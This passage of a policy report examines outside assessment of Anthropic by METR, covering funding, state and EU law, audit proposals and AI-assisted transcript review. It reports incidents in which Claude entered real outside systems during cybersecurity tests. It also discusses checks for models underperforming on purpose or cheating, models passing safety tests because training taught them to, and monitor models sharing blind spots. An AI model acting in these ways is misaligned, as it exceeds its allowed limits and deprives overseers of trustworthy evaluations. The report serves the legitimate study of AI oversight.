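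The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to respond when AI speeds up its research beyond a certain point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether METR is independent enough

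On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get nearly the same access as its own employees. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026), but it can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such teams to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also accepts free use of AI models that would cost a customer millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation,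 a research institute. The programme was funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, though Gyges concedes there is no proof that Coefficient meant the money for METR. A bank supervisor also has the government's backing, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

The social ties would be hard to defend under the rules for financial auditors. But unlike an audit firm, METR refuses payment from the companies it checks. It has also repeatedly criticised Anthropic in print. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Given this record, METR is unlikely to simply approve whatever it reads, but an assessor with fewer friends at the company might have pressed harder.

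Anthropic's power to end METR's access is the more serious weakness. METR could announce that Anthropic had done so, which would considerably embarrass the company so soon after Amodei's promise. But embarrassment works best on a company that wants to look careful, and a less careful company doesn't have to give METR access at all.

Even an assessor without legal power can prompt a company to examine its own records more closely. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, its staff were gathering transcripts to give to METR when they found a set that the search had missed. METR had not yet read any of these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

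### Anthropic's revenue and the assessors' budgets

Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which is about $185 million a day. METR had an operating budget of $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. It secured about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

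| Assessor's money | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's operating budget for 2025 | $8.2 million | 1 hour |
| METR's new commitments, early to mid-2026 | $71 million | 9 hours |
| UK AISI's yearly funding | £66 million | About half a day |

Most of Anthropic's revenue pays for computing and staff, so it does not have billions to give assessors. But a 0.1% levy on annualized revenue would raise $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly as much as METR raised in its best six months. The industry can therefore afford to fund assessors better, and the shortage of money comes from who pays for them.

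Staff numbers are just as uneven. Gyges counts about 35 employees at METR and thousands at Anthropic. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that it needs people who understand the newest safety research and has to compete with the AI companies to hire them.

A small budget can also distort the findings. A model that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed if the tester pays for a hundred. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate how dangerous a model is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A company would therefore have some reason to prefer an assessor that cannot afford long tests.

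### What the law requires at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, does not require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can comply by stating that none did. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

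New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Like California's law, it does not require outside audits.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The existing state laws may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. He found the draft stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Amodei points out that his company supported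 SB 53 when doing so was politically risky, and says it argued for a stronger version.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter while there are so few evaluators. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but it helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. That is about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The detailed reports go to the Commission,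 but the public may see only a summary.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has gone further than any AI regulator. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, it then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

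The Federal Trade Commission can make executives answer questions under oath, which METR cannot do. But its authority is limited to enforcing a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It would have a strong case against a company that promised customers a safeguard worked while knowing it did not. It might have no power over a company that made no promise and harmed no consumer, even if that company's next model was dangerous. The commission is also part of a government that has clashed with Anthropic over military matters, so people may suspect it of bias against the company, whereas they may suspect METR of favoring AI companies. An assessor independent of both the companies and the White House might treat the companies more fairly.

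### Proposals for an AI audit profession

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent auditing of AI companies. It wants to develop standards and leave the audits to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited examination of particular systems, roughly the best that companies allow today. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously and could detect a company trying to deceive them, which would make their findings reliable enough for a treaty between rival countries. Insurers, investors and large customers might demand audits before any legislature does.

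Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is vague, and by itself it does not settle what these assessors may see or whom they may tell.

Small developers can reasonably object to the cost of audits. A $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but ruinous for a startup with $20 million in the bank, so most proposals cover only the largest companies.

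Secrecy is harder to manage, because an assessor that holds the secrets of five AI companies is an attractive target for thieves and spies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not access anything sensitive.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the idea of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify or refute. A model may also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra therefore wants assessors to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could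 judge the assessors as well as the companies. She cites METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which METR described its methods but not the prompts it had used.

Cotra argues persuasively that certifying an AI company as safe would mislead people today, because nobody agrees on what a clean opinion should mean. Her argument is less persuasive as a reason to delay outside inspection, and she does not use it as one. Accountants examined the books of British railway companies in the nineteenth century, long before modern auditing standards existed, and those standards grew partly out of what they found. Her remedy also depends on the companies. Six weeks after she wrote, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence.

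Assessors may be lenient with whoever pays them, a familiar problem in company audits. Funding them through donations avoids this, but donations could stop, and donors have interests of their own. A public body could instead collect a levy from AI companies and choose each company's assessor, as England's Audit Commission once chose auditors for councils. Companies would still pay for their assessments but could not reward a lenient assessor with another contract.

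A legal duty would not by itself produce enough qualified assessors. If ten companies each needed a team of 20, they would need 200 people in total, several times METR's staff. England's council audits broke down partly because of a similar shortage of qualified auditors.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. A listed company in the United States must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, describe the main risks to its business, and promptly report certain important events. The revenue figure of $17 billion comes from such a filing. People who wanted to know OpenAI's revenue that autumn had to rely on leaked documents and argue about how the company had counted it.

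Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them. If Anthropic told shareholders that its monitoring was sound while its managers knew otherwise, and the share price fell when the truth came out, a court could order it to hand over internal documents. This risk gives its lawyers a reason to check safety claims that once appeared only in a blog post, though they may make the claims vaguer in response.

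The accountants who audit Anthropic check its revenue, debts and financial controls, and give no opinion on whether Claude is safe. Securities law focuses on information that would matter to a reasonable investor, so harm to outsiders counts only if it also affects shareholders. An incident that cost Anthropic $10 million would amount to 0.06% of one quarter's revenue, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police cost it almost nothing. Anthropic could probably leave such an incident out of its filings unless it threatened the company's reputation or led to new regulation.

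### Assessors that use the company's own AI

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People spending five minutes on each would have needed about 770,000 hours, or 11 years for a staff of 35 working full time. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

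METR also relies on AI. In 2025 it used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. At Anthropic in 2026, data analysis took up most of the free access METR received.

AI has been much less useful for deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they study are getting harder to measure. Assessors can therefore automate much of the reading, but they still need experienced people to choose what to look for, and they struggle to hire them.

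Using the company's own model is a further problem because, for example, Claude may share the blind spots of the Claude models it is checking. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct and Claude overlooks 200 of them. If a model from another company also misses a fifth, but for unrelated reasons, having it check the transcripts too would reduce the number overlooked to about 40. A second reading by Claude might leave nearly all 200. The company also decides which version of the model the assessor gets and, unless they agree otherwise, may be able to see what the assessor asks it. Anthropic's risk report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which can help find mistakes but is not an outside opinion.

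An assessor can reduce these risks by using a rival company's model, or by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, although the company being assessed may refuse to let its confidential transcripts leave its premises. The assessor can also hide a hundred invented cases of misconduct among the real transcripts and count how many Claude flags. That would measure how well Claude finds the kinds of misconduct the assessor has already thought of.
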